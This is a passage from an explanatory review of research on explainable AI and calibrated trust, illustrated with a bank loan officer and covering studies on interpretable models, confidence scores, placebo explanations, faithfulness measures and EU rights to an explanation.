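- The officer must detect it, which she won't do if it is behind a small link that she never opens.
- She must use it properly. If she gives more weight to one memorable default than to a test on thousands of loans, the result won't help her.

A faithful explanation can still fail at any of the last three of the four steps. Research on faithfulness mostly concerns the first step, while researchers who test comprehension concentrate on the fourth. The second and third steps depend on decisions about screens and documents that may be unrelated to the explainer.

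Schlicker and colleagues also distinguish an accurate assessment from a justified one. An officer may sensibly weigh every cue she has and still misjudge the AI because she had no way of knowing that two branches record late payments differently. Her trust in the AI is then justified but inaccurate. The bank should find a way to show her where the payment records come from, since a course about over-reliance wouldn't help.

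Researchers have begun to apply this account to particular products. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) uses it for automated investment advice, and *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (2025) uses it to compare a university's chatbot with ChatGPT. The second paper argues that the same reasoning applies to single features, so researchers could compare users' beliefs about a system's privacy with its actual privacy.

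### Trust that comes from other people

Schlicker and colleagues argue that trust can start earlier than the dependency diagram shows. The officer may hear about the AI long before she sees an output. The vendor has tested it, a certification body has approved it, the bank's chief executive has praised it in a speech, and a colleague says it saves her an hour a day. Each has assessed the system and passed on a "secondary cue", which is evidence from another person's judgement instead of directly from the system.

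In this account, trust can move forward, from the providers to the user, as well as backward. Sperrle and colleagues partly allow for this, since their imaginary user likes a technology company before trying its product, but they treat that liking as a personal bias that affects the backward process. For an officer whose employer has told her to start using the AI, the forward process may well come first.

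Secondary cues are useful because few officers could audit an AI themselves, but information is lost as it passes along the chain. Schlicker and colleagues give the example of a developer who tells a certification body how accurate a system is but omits two more detailed measures of its errors. At the bank, the vendor might report that its AI is right 90 per cent of the time without mentioning how many of the people it would refuse go on to repay. Some secondary cues are fraudulent, and Schlicker and colleagues cite Volkswagen's emissions data as an example.

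Even an honest cue can mislead if the person who produced it had different standards from the person relying on it. A certifier might label the loan AI "fair" because it approves the same share of applicants from every neighbourhood, while the officer might take "fair" to mean that two people with the same finances get the same answer. The AI could meet the certifier's standard and fail the officer's without either of them having made a mistake about the AI. Schlicker and colleagues conclude that trustworthiness is always relative to someone's standards, much as Jacovi and colleagues define it relative to a contract. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that certifiers and others who vouch for a system should state the standards they used.

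### What happens inside the user

In the dependency diagram, the user is a single block at the end of the chain. Alarcon and Capiola, of the US Air Force Research Laboratory, divide what happens in that block into stages. In their terms, explainability is information that the machine provides, interpretability is the user's effort to make sense of it, and understanding is the user's resulting picture of the system.

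A photograph of an airliner illustrates the first two stages. LIME identifies the parts of the picture that led a classifier to label it a civilian aircraft. A developer can show these parts on a black background or highlight them on the original photograph. The second version is easier to interpret, although LIME's output is identical. Poor presentation can therefore hinder a user's understanding of a faithful explanation, even if every earlier part of the chain is sound.

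Alarcon and Capiola predict that general beliefs about machines will shape a user's first impression of an AI, then lose influence as the user learns more about it. One such belief is that a machine should be abandoned after a single error. An officer who believes this might give up on a good AI in her first week and so never get the information that could change her mind.

They also argue that trust isn't the only attitude that leads people to rely on an AI or ignore it. They classify several attitudes by whether the user's feelings are positive or negative and how much mental effort she makes. A user with positive feelings is complacent if she makes little effort and curious if she makes a lot. A user with negative feelings who makes a lot of effort is suspicious. These distinctions are useful because two officers may both accept a recommendation, but a curious one might open the payment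 record first, while a complacent one wouldn't.

Alarcon and Capiola offer predictions for other researchers to test, but some are close to being true by definition. They define suspicion as a negative state with high mental effort, then predict that negative feelings and high effort will result in suspicion. They also list under-reliance among the attitudes, although it is a behavior. Their prediction that general beliefs become less important is much better because an experiment could disprove it.

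### What the dependency diagram leaves out

Sperrle and colleagues call their diagram preliminary and name several things it omits, including feedback. The arrows end at the user, but her actions can change the data. If the officer refuses everyone from one postcode for a year, the next version of the model will have no new evidence that people there repay their loans. Lee and See's loop includes the effect of relying on a machine, but they were thinking of one operator's experience, not a model that learns from it.

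The diagram also omits interaction. If an officer can lower the applicant's debts on screen and see whether the recommendation changes, she can test the AI herself, which may affect her trust differently from reading a finished chart.

A third omission is the implementation, the software that puts a model into practice. Sperrle and colleagues say that in their experience this is a common source of errors. If a programmer confuses years with months, an applicant who has been in his job for six years will appear to have started six months ago. The bar chart will then correctly show that the model added 4 points to his risk for a short time in the job.

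The applicant is also missing, unless he is the user. He has the most to lose from a wrong refusal, and he may know things that nobody else in the chain does, such as that he never missed those payments.

A more serious limitation is that the arrows have no strengths. They show that the explanation depends on the data, but not how much a given fault in the data would change the officer's trust, or whether it would matter more than a fault in the explainer. Some researchers have started to measure single links. For example, the thesis *From Explanation to Trust* (2025) includes a study of COVID-19 cases that connects how people evaluate explanations with how much they say they trust the AI. For the chain as a whole, the diagram works as a checklist of places to look for faults. If our bank could afford only one improvement, it couldn't use the diagram to choose between standardising its payment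 records, replacing the explainer and retraining the officer.

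## The view that trust should rest on testing, not explanation

Some sceptics think the loan officer should ask for test results instead of reasons when deciding whether to trust her AI. A bank can count how often its AI is right even if it can't find every fault in the chain. Similarly, doctors recommend paracetamol without fully knowing how it relieves pain, because trials have shown that it does. Other sceptics would accept reasons, but only from a model simple enough to read.

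### Readable models in place of explained ones

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that any explanation of a model too complicated to read must be wrong somewhere. If an explanation matched a bank's lending model completely, the bank could use the explanation instead of the model. If it matches 90 per cent of the time, it is wrong about one applicant in ten, and the loan officer doesn't know which one. This argument works best against explainers that imitate the model, as LIME does. A counterfactual can be accurate without replacing the model, because it applies to only one applicant. The bank can check it by changing that applicant's income and running the model again.

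An explanation can also match a model's outputs and still give the wrong reasons for them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model that used race to approximate COMPAS's scores, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. But age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a model that uses race can imitate one that doesn't. ProPublica's model therefore couldn't show whether COMPAS depends on race.

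Rudin would replace COMPAS with a model people can read. COMPAS needs more than 130 facts about each person. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of them, more than half of the forms will contain a mistake. A machine-learned alternative has three rules. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three earlier offences. On data from one Florida county, it was about as accurate as COMPAS. A judge can also see what the rules leave out, such as the seriousness of the current crime. Rudin suspects that many judges don't know COMPAS ignores that too.

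Rudin calls it a myth that a readable model must be less accurate, at least for tables of meaningful facts. In a project Rudin describes, which predicted failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 per cent on a fixed set of data. The team gained much more by reading the results, finding mistakes in the data and correcting them. Rudin therefore suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever a readable model performs equally well. A weaker rule would make companies report how accurate a readable model would be.

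This is a good argument about most loan files, which are tables of meaningful facts. Rudin thinks developers can also build some readability into image models. But if the bank's AI is a language model that reads letters and business plans, no readable model can yet do the same work.

### Reassurance without accuracy

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue that hospitals should rely on thorough validation of AI instead of explanations. They argue that, for an individual patient, current explanation methods are unlikely to win clinicians' trust, show how the AI reaches its decisions or reduce bias, as people hope they will. For our bank, validation would mean testing the AI on old loans left out of its training data, then on loans from another region, and reporting the results separately for groups such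 as the self-employed.

Babic and colleagues, quoted in HealthExec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’*, say post-hoc explanations give people "ersatz understanding". Unlike Rudin, they accept that the black box is typically the most accurate model. An experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) is consistent with their concern. Participants were right 49.8 per cent of the time after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8 per cent after also seeing an explanation, yet their confidence rose.

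### When the bank and the applicant want different things

In the cases so far, the person giving the explanation has wanted it to help. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) consider cases where the two sides have opposed interests. Our applicant may want to show that the refusal was discriminatory. The bank has to give him an explanation, but would prefer one he can't use against it.

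The bank could choose an explanation that suits it without lying, because explainers disagree and the bank can choose among them, along with their settings and the group they compare the applicant with. Counterfactuals leave even more choice. Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person in a set of German credit records with 20 facts about each borrower. The bank could truthfully tell the applicant that he needed a higher income without mentioning that a different postcode would also have got him the loan.

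The explanation also depends on the choice of model. Bordt and colleagues trained two kinds of model on the German records and generated counterfactuals for a typical borrower about whom both models agreed. Fewer than half of the counterfactuals that changed the first model's decision also changed the second's. A bank could therefore switch models to change the reasons it gives without changing the decision.

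An outside examiner could check whether the explanations are consistent with the AI only if the bank lets her run the AI on cases she chooses. Bordt and colleagues argue that with that access, she should ignore the explanations and test the AI directly. For instance, she could submit pairs of applications that differ only in postcode and count how often the answer changes. They admit that researchers don't yet know how much an examiner can establish this way.

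Bordt and colleagues accept that explanations are useful when everyone involved wants the same thing, such as when a company develops a diagnostic tool with the doctors who will use it. The loan officer's position is less clear, because her bank wants her to catch the AI's mistakes but the AI's vendor may prefer that she miss them.

### What the officer would see instead

The simplest replacement for an explanation is a tested accuracy figure, but the officer can't tell from an average whether a particular applicant is an exception. Suppose the AI is right about 90 per cent of all applicants. If one applicant in ten is self-employed, it could be right about 93 per cent of employees and only 63 per cent of the self-employed. An officer who knows only the average will trust the AI too much when it assesses self-employed applicants.

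A confidence score is specific to each case. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, had 72 people predict whether individuals in a 1994 US census sample earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants made their own prediction and then chose whether to use the AI's. Half of them saw a confidence score, given as how many times out of ten the AI was right about similar people. Those who saw the score used the AI's prediction more often when its confidence was above 80 per cent, whereas those who didn't trusted it about equally at every confidence level.

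Better-placed trust did not make people's final answers more accurate. The AI was right 75 per cent of the time and people alone 65 per cent, but both did poorly on the same cases. When people relied on their own judgement because of a low score, they were no more accurate than the AI. Zhang and colleagues also showed nine people SHAP charts instead of scores and found no effect on trust or accuracy, though the sample was too small to rule one out.

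Another option is to show the AI's record on similar past cases. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) compared this with other displays in a study of 272 people, who judged whether Californians earned more than $80,000. They defined "similar" by training a decision tree to separate the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. Each branch ended in a group of people, and participants saw how often the AI had been right about that group. The AI was right in 80 per cent of the 40 test cases.

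| What participants saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The AI's prediction | 79.0% |
| Prediction and overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Prediction and confidence score | 82.5% |
| Prediction and record on similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without AI. Their averages also exceeded the AI's own 80 per cent, which is encouraging, although the margin is small.

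Behzad and colleagues chose the cases so that the confidence score and the record gave fair warning of four of the AI's eight wrong answers and were misleadingly high for the other four. Displays that gave a warning cut the odds that people would accept the wrong answer by roughly 40 to 45 per cent, compared with showing the prediction alone. But people also followed the misleading displays, and the odds were then 2.8 times as high with the confidence score and 1.9 times as high with the record as with the prediction alone.

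*Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026), which reports the same study to clinicians, describes the record on similar cases as especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. The original figures don't support this. In those cases, showing people the record made them more likely to accept the wrong answer than showing the prediction alone, and the record's effect was not statistically different from that of the confidence score.

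A record also needs enough similar cases. If the bank finds only ten past applicants like this one and the AI was right about seven, its real accuracy for such people could plausibly be anywhere from 40 to 89 per cent. A broader definition of "similar" would give a more precise estimate, but for people who resemble him less.

### Evidence without a recommendation

All these displays still give the officer an answer to accept or reject. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) thinks this is the mistake. He imagines two friends with good judgement, Bluster and Prudence. Bluster always tells you what to do and then defends it. Prudence asks what you are considering and gives you evidence for and against it. When Miller described them in a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster.

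Miller gives the example of a tool like Prudence that helps doctors diagnose skin lesions. It narrows seven possible conditions to three, without choosing between them. If the doctor asks about basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, the tool lists the lesion's colour, scarring and occasional bleeding as evidence for it, and its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour as evidence against. The doctor can then ask about the other two. A loan officer could likewise ask for the evidence for and against approving a loan, refusing it or offering a smaller one.

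Miller reasons that a recommendation makes people fixate on one option. He cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it made the best decisions. Those who stuck to their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better.

He admits that people who ignore explanations may also ignore evidence, and that weighing evidence takes more effort. He recommends the approach for important decisions that people have time to consider, so it may not suit an officer with forty files to clear by five o'clock. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) reports a first trial in which the approach raised accuracy and reduced reliance, but slightly increased under-reliance. Testing is still needed, because a model determines what counts as evidence and how strong it is.

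### Readable models can overwhelm people

Miller also doubts that a readable model helps much with a decision, since users have to work out the options and trade-offs themselves. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested readable models in four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments.

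The model predicted an apartment's price from either two or eight features, multiplying each by a fixed amount and adding up the results. Some participants saw this arithmetic and others saw only the predicted price. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, so any difference in behaviour had to come from how the experimenters presented the model.

People who saw the arithmetic of the two-feature model were best at predicting its outputs. But on ordinary apartments they followed it no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box. Following it more closely would have made their estimates more accurate.

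The experimenters also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its estimate was far too high. People who could see the arithmetic corrected this error less than people who couldn't, and the same thing happened in a second experiment with lower prices. The extra detail probably kept them from noticing the odd layout. When the experimenters added a note that the apartment was unusual, the difference almost disappeared.

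This is a serious problem for the idea that readable models will let users catch mistakes. Rudin suggests people can handle seven items at once, give or take two, so even the eight-feature model should have been manageable. However, the participants were not property experts, and the experiments didn't test the benefit Rudin saw in New York, where specialists had time to study a model and correct its data.

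### People who need to contest a decision

Test results are also of little use to an applicant whom a bank refuses because his file contains someone else's missed payments. Knowing that the AI is right about 90 per cent of applicants doesn't show him the mistake. If the bank gives two missed payments as the reason, he can reply that he never missed any.

European law gives some people a right to this kind of information. An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people in this position "a genuine right to an explanation", mainly so that they can contest the decision. The explanation must describe the procedure "actually applied" in a form the person can understand.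 Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), suggests that saying how far different personal data would have changed the result could be appropriate, which is close to a counterfactual.

That ruling concerns decisions that a machine makes alone, so it may not help an applicant whose file a loan officer really reviews. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act goes further. If a decision-maker used the output of certain high-risk systems, including those that assess credit, people whom the decision significantly affects can ask what role the AI played and what the main elements of the decision were.

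It is unclear when people can start using the right in Article 86. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed many of the rules for high-risk AI systems, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, gives the new date as 2 December 2027 and says the delay applies to sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. Article 86 is in a different chapter, but it depends on the definition of "high-risk" in one of those sections.

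The Austrian case also supports Bordt and colleagues' warning about opposed interests. Dun & Bradstreet gave the customer information indicating that she had very good credit, although its actual assessment had led to the refusal. She couldn't have learned the reason for the refusal from that explanation. Under the ruling, a company that wants to withhold details as trade secrets must give them to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

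## Can scores and ratings tell good explanations from bad ones?

A bank choosing between two explainers could let its loan officers work with each for several months and then compare their decisions. This would take a long time, and the bank would need to know how the loans turned out. Running a deletion test on both explainers, or asking the officers which one they prefer, would be much quicker. But these quicker methods are useful only if the explainer that does better on them also helps the officers more.

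*Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) found only a few studies that compared automatic scores for explanations with evidence from people, and recommended that researchers always make the comparison. The evidence could be how well people perform with the AI, how long they take, or how they rate the explanation. The choice matters because a score that predicts ratings perfectly could still be useless for predicting performance. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) adds that researchers who try to improve an explainer's score implicitly assume that the score reflects how well people will understand the model.

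### Scores that a program computes

*A Human-Centered Validation of the Explainability-Performance Coefficient* (2026) compares one automatic score with human knowledge. For film reviews, it examines whether explanations with higher scores agree better with people's knowledge of which words express positive or negative feelings. For photographs, it compares the parts an explainer highlights with regions people marked by hand.

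Both comparisons measure plausibility, so an explainer would score worse for correctly reporting that the newsgroup classifier relied on "Posting". Agreement with human markings also does not show whether the explanations would help anyone make a decision.

He, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025), in *Believing without Seeing*, came closer to testing this. They studied models that answer questions about pictures for people who can't see the pictures, such as blind users. In one example, a model says it is noon in a photograph when the right answer is afternoon. It cites the shadows and a clock on a building, which sounds convincing to someone who can't see the clock.

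This explanation scored 0.98, 1.00 and 0.88 out of 1 on three measures that other researchers had designed for text. They measure whether an explanation supports the answer, adds information and agrees with common sense. An explanation of a wrong answer can do all three. Across three models and three sets of questions, explanations of right answers scored on average only 0.100, 0.004 and 0.011 higher than explanations of wrong ones.

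He et al. therefore proposed two new scores. Visual fidelity is the share of an explanation's claims about the picture that a second model confirms by looking at it. This score compares the explanation with the picture, not with the model that produced it, so despite its name it doesn't measure faithfulness. Contrastiveness measures how strongly the explanation supports the chosen answer compared with the alternatives. When the two scores were multiplied, right answers averaged 0.161 higher than wrong ones. This is an improvement, but the difference is still small, and for GPT-4o's answers to questions from blind users, wrong answers scored slightly higher. He et al. mainly blame the answer key, which rejected some valid answers.

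They then asked people to judge whether a model's answers were right without seeing the pictures. Each version of the display had 30 participants per set of questions. On one set, showing the combined score alongside the explanation raised people's accuracy by 11.1 percentage points, excluding cases where they said they were unsure. The share of wrong answers that people believed also fell by 15.4 points. Showing a random number in place of the combined score did not work as well.

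This is good evidence that the score is worth showing to users, but it doesn't show that explanations with higher scores are more helpful. People may just have used the number to judge whether the answer was right. When He and colleagues relabelled the same numbers as general "AI confidence", the results hardly changed. To test whether the score measures explanation quality, researchers would have to hide it and compare people who read high-scoring explanations with people who read low-scoring explanations of the same answers.

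### High marks from a language model

*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested whether explanations rated highly for quality are useful. The judges were two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, which had also written the explanations, and no people took part in the experiments. In an earlier study, the two models' explanations had averaged 4.29 and 4.66 out of 5 for qualities such as plausibility and coherence.

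The explanations were about a model that forecast a French household's weekly electricity use. In five experiments, the judges made 2,730 judgements about forecasts for 60 weeks. They always saw the forecast and the inputs, and in the comparisons below they also saw SHAP scores. Some judges also saw a written explanation, but in the fourth experiment explanations came only with the examples they studied beforehand.

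| Task | Correct without written explanations | Correct with written explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how far off the forecast is | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| The same task, in an experiment that also used placebos | 45.0% | 47.9% |
| Predict how the forecast would change if the inputs changed | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Estimate how far off a forecast is after studying five examples | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Recognise that a forecast from normal inputs is reliable | 95.0% | 98.3% |
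| Recognise that a forecast from corrupted inputs is unreliable | 30.0% | 15.0% |

The differences in the first four rows are small enough to be due to chance. The last two rows come from the fifth experiment, in which Lukassen and colleagues replaced the household's recent electricity use with figures that made no sense for the season, such as very low use in winter. The written explanations described what the model did with these figures as if nothing were wrong. The equivalent at our bank would be a clerk typing an income of £3,000 instead of £30,000, and the system then producing a sensible paragraph about how a low income raises the risk of default.

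Explanations halved the share of corrupted cases that the judges caught. They also made the judges slightly more likely to accept normal cases, so the explanations seem to have pushed the judges towards answering "reliable" regardless of the inputs. A developer who tested the explanations only on normal cases would have missed the harm.

It is hard to know how far these results apply to people. The judges already had the SHAP scores, which a language model can probably read more easily than a loan officer can, so a written explanation might help the loan officer more. Lukassen and colleagues suspect that people would do worse than the models, because fluent writing sways them more easily. The experiments do show that an explanation can get high marks for quality without being useful to a language model. But all the explanations came from methods that had scored well, so the experiments can't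 show whether explanations with higher marks tend to be more useful.

### Explanations with nothing in them

People's ratings of explanations may be no better a guide than computed scores. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) cites the 2020 work by Buçinca and colleagues as part of the evidence that people don't necessarily make better decisions with the explanations they prefer. That work also cast doubt on tests of understanding.

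Placebo explanations, which contain no real reason, are a simple way to test ratings. Our loan officer might read, "The system recommends refusal because its assessment of this application does not support approval." If she rates this as highly as a real explanation, her ratings do not measure how informative an explanation is. The idea comes from a 1978 psychology paper by Langer, Blank and Chanowitz about the uninformative reasons people give one another.

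In 2019, Eiband and colleagues tested placebo explanations in a prototype app that gave nutrition advice. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) reports that the placebos raised people's trust in the app, and their sense of understanding it, about as much as real explanations did. The study was small. The paper also describes research by Nourani and colleagues in which explanations that contradicted people's expectations made them think a system was less accurate. So not every bad explanation is reassuring. Placebos may raise trust partly because they contain nothing for people to disagree with.

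Lukassen and colleagues gave their language-model judges a different kind of placebo, an explanation of some other week's forecast. The judges' average confidence was 3.81 out of 5 with no written explanation, 3.90 with a placebo and 3.95 with the right explanation. The researchers conclude that the presence of text raised confidence, whatever the text contained. The evidence is fairly weak, because the rise with placebos just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. In another of their experiments, adding a written explanation to the SHAP scores and accuracy figures did not clearly raise confidence.

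Shymanski and colleagues expected almost any coherent explanation to satisfy people more than none. They tested this by teaching online participants two chess tactics, the fork and the pin. Everyone did practice puzzles in which a computer recommended the best move after a mistake. One group saw only the recommendation. A second group also saw a placebo explanation, such as "This move is the most advantageous." A third group saw an explanation they could use again, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn." Everyone then did test puzzles without help. The researchers wrote the explanations, so the experiment tests kinds of explanation rather than a particular explainer.

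| Group | Average practice score | Average test score |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.119 | 0.110 |
| Placebo | 0.130 | 0.102 |
| Useful explanation | 0.126 | 0.129 |

People scored higher if they solved a puzzle quickly and in few moves. The placebo group did well in practice but worst in the test, where they could no longer rely on the recommendations. The group with useful explanations did significantly better in the test than the placebo group, but not significantly better than the group with no explanations.

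On the questionnaires, however, the three groups did not differ significantly in their satisfaction with the practice or the computer, or in how well they thought the computer explained things. A researcher who had used only the questionnaires would therefore have had no reason to prefer the explanation that taught people something.

Neither the placebos nor the useful explanations raised satisfaction, which also contradicts the claim that most explanations do. The group with no explanations may have been the most satisfied. Shymanski and colleagues suggest that the explanations annoyed people because the rest of the screen blurred whenever one appeared.

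Two weaknesses make the chess experiment less convincing. Only about 30 people in each group answered the questionnaire, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference in satisfaction. Shymanski and colleagues also excluded 163 of the 371 attempts at test puzzles because they were unfinished, took more than five minutes or included more than ten mistakes. This removed attempts by people who were guessing, but it may also have removed attempts by people whom the explanations had failed to help.

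### Preferred formats and planted errors

Researchers can also test people's preferences with reasoning traces, by planting a mistake in a trace and seeing who finds it. Lim and colleagues showed 50 students arithmetic, factual and logic problems, with GPT-5's answers and reasoning in six formats. They used only problems that the model had answered correctly in every format, then added one error to some of the traces. The students also said which format they found most helpful overall.

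| Format | Preferred it overall | Noticed the planted error | Raised a false alarm | Found the right step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 96.2% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 91.7% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Several attempts and a majority vote | 0% | 93.5% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| A plan, then the solution | 26% | 95.8% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| A series of smaller questions | 22% | 92.3% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
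| A template from earlier problems | 14% | 96.3% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

The remaining 10 per cent of students had no preference. The last column covers only cases where a student named a particular step as wrong. The columns for noticing errors and raising false alarms also count students who said they couldn't tell whether there was an error.

Students noticed nearly all the errors in every format, so the formats differ mainly in the last two columns. The most popular format, a plan followed by a solution, was one of the worst for identifying which step contained the error. Plain reasoning was the best for this and had the fewest false alarms. If the officer suspects a mistake in a trace about a loan but picks the wrong step, she may change a correct figure and leave the real mistake in place.

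The differences in false-alarm rates could easily be due to chance, since most of the rates come from about 25 judgements, and the lowest and highest are 2 false alarms out of 26 and 5 out of 24. The difference in finding the right step is less likely to be due to chance, since students found it in 21 of 22 cases with plain reasoning and 12 of 21 with a plan. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, though, because Lim and colleagues planted errors in the factual questions for only two of the six formats.

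Lim and colleagues emphasise how far preferences differed from performance, but the answers to some of their narrower questions matched performance more closely. Asked which format made errors easiest to detect, more students chose plain reasoning than any other format. They also rated it the easiest to understand, at 4.12 out of 5, compared with 3.62 for the plan. But they rated the series of smaller questions only 3.28, even though they were nearly as good at finding the right step with it as with plain reasoning. Answers to a specific question may therefore predict performance better than answers to "Which do you prefer?", but still not reliably.

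### Making the explanation less accurate

None of these experiments tests whether people do better with explanations that are more faithful to the model. The most direct test is to keep the AI the same and vary how faithful its explanations are.

In *Impact of Fidelity and Robustness of Machine Learning Explanations on User Trust*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues had 30 people predict school students' grades in three sets of tasks, one with accurate explanation charts, one with inaccurate charts and one with no charts. They adjusted LIME and SHAP charts by hand so that the accurate ones matched a separate measure of which facts influenced the model and the inaccurate ones differed greatly from it.

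People's stated trust was about the same in all three conditions. They made appropriate decisions more often with charts than without, but the charts' accuracy made no significant difference. Wang and colleagues call the share of appropriate decisions "behaviour-based trust" and conclude that people trusted both kinds of chart. The name is confusing because someone can make a good decision by ignoring a chart she distrusts.

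If accurate and inaccurate charts help people equally, faithfulness scores can't predict how much an explanation will help. But 30 people are too few to rule out a real difference. Wang and colleagues also told participants to use the true importance of each fact as well as the charts, which could have protected them from the inaccurate ones. They also cite an earlier study by Papenmeier and colleagues in which inaccurate written explanations reduced trust.

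*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* uses a better design, which gives 200 people explanations with varying degrees of correctness and measures their understanding. This can show whether understanding declines steadily as explanations get worse or falls only when the errors are large. If small errors are harmless, a bank has little reason to pay for an explainer that scores slightly better on a deletion test.

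Wang and colleagues also varied how stable the explanations were. In the stable version, small changes to a student's details produced only small changes in the chart. People made more appropriate decisions with stable charts, but their stated trust again did not differ, so a questionnaire alone would not have shown the effect.

### When people say one thing and do another

A user's stated trust in an AI is a poor measure of an explanation if the explanation changes the user's decisions without changing what they say. This seems to have happened in an experiment reported in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, 2026), in which 218 people rated six applicants for a job as an insurance and finance clerk. Participants saw each applicant's CV and an AI's estimate of the applicant's suitability. The estimate was accurate for three applicants and 40 per cent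 too low for the other three.

Half the participants also saw a bar chart of how five facts had affected the estimate. When the estimate was too low, the chart was wrong as well. For instance, one chart showed an applicant's final grade as a strong disadvantage, although the grade on the CV was above average. Hunsicker and colleagues hoped that people would notice such contradictions and reject the estimate.

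People who saw the charts stayed closer to the AI's wrong estimates than people who didn't. The charts made little difference when the AI was right. They also raised people's average rating of their own understanding of the AI from 2.58 to 3.04 out of 5. Stated trust hardly changed, and its correlation with seeing the charts was -0.04. A researcher with only the questionnaires would have concluded that the charts improved understanding and didn't affect trust, and would have missed that they made people more likely to accept the AI's mistakes.

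Hunsicker and colleagues found the effect on behaviour in an exploratory analysis, after their main hypothesis about explanations had failed, so someone should repeat the experiment before a bank relies on it. People who said they trusted the AI more tended to stay closer to its estimates, with a correlation of -0.52 between stated trust and distance from the estimates. The trust questionnaire was therefore a reasonable guide to which people would follow the AI, even though it did not reflect the effect of the charts.

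*The Dynamics of Trust in XAI* (Abbaspour Onari, Baer and colleagues, 2026) found a different kind of gap. In the study, 360 people classified mushrooms as edible or poisonous. Everyone first practised on five mushrooms with SHAP charts, and about half could change a mushroom's features to see how the AI's estimate changed. For each of 20 new mushrooms, shown without charts, they then either decided for themselves or handed the decision to the AI without seeing its answer. They gained 15 points for a right answer, while for a wrong one some people lost 10 points and others lost 25.

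Participants let the AI make only 35 per cent of the decisions. They were wrong in 44.8 per cent of the decisions they made themselves, while the AI's error rate was 19.67 per cent. At those rates, with the low penalty, the AI would gain about 10 points per decision on average and a participant about 4. With the high penalty, the AI would gain about 7 and a participant would lose about 3. Yet the size of the penalty did not significantly affect how often people used the AI, and neither did being able to change the features during practice.

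After the test, most participants said they were inclined to trust the AI, and their stated trust was higher than before. Abbaspour Onari and colleagues think trust rose because participants had seen how well the AI did when they used it. The researchers call handing a decision over to the AI "demonstrated trust" and consider it a better measure than a questionnaire because people have to accept a risk. It is a strict kind of reliance, since people can't check the AI's answer before accepting it.

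But people can trust an AI without relying on it, especially in a game where trying to identify mushrooms is part of the fun, so the gap doesn't prove that their answers were insincere. The experiment is better evidence that researchers shouldn't use stated trust to predict how often people will use an AI. It reveals little about explanations, because participants had none when they made the decisions that counted.

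### Which measure to use for what

A bank can still use scores and ratings, as long as it doesn't expect them to answer questions they weren't designed for. The evidence so far supports roughly this division:

| What the bank wants to know | What it should use |
|---|---|
| Does the explainer report what the model did? | Several faithfulness tests, including checks on models whose rules it knows |
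| Do officers find the explanations clear, or annoying? | Ratings, with specific questions |
| Can officers predict what the AI will recommend? | Prediction tests that include changed cases |
| How do officers feel about the AI? | A trust questionnaire |
| Will officers use the AI when they have a choice? | Records of what they do |
| Do explanations improve decisions? | Decisions on cases with known answers, including some where the AI is wrong |

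For the last question, the bank should compare real explanations with placebos as well as with no explanation. If officers do equally well with both, any benefit doesn't come from the explanations' content. The bank should also include files with errors in the data, because Lukassen and colleagues found harm only when the inputs were wrong.

The main argument against using faithfulness scores to predict usefulness is the lack of evidence that they do. A strong correlation between the scores and people's decisions, across many explainers and several tasks, would justify using the scores instead of a trial with officers when the trial is too expensive. If large studies found no correlation, the scores would still be useful to auditors.

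Ratings need stronger evidence, because in several of these experiments people's behaviour differed while their ratings did not. Choosing an explainer by its ratings would be justified only if people repeatedly rated real explanations differently from placebos and gave higher ratings to the explanations that led to better decisions. It is probably best to start with narrower questions, such as asking officers which explanation made it easiest to find a mistake and then checking whether they found it.

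## Do explanations help people trust the right answers?

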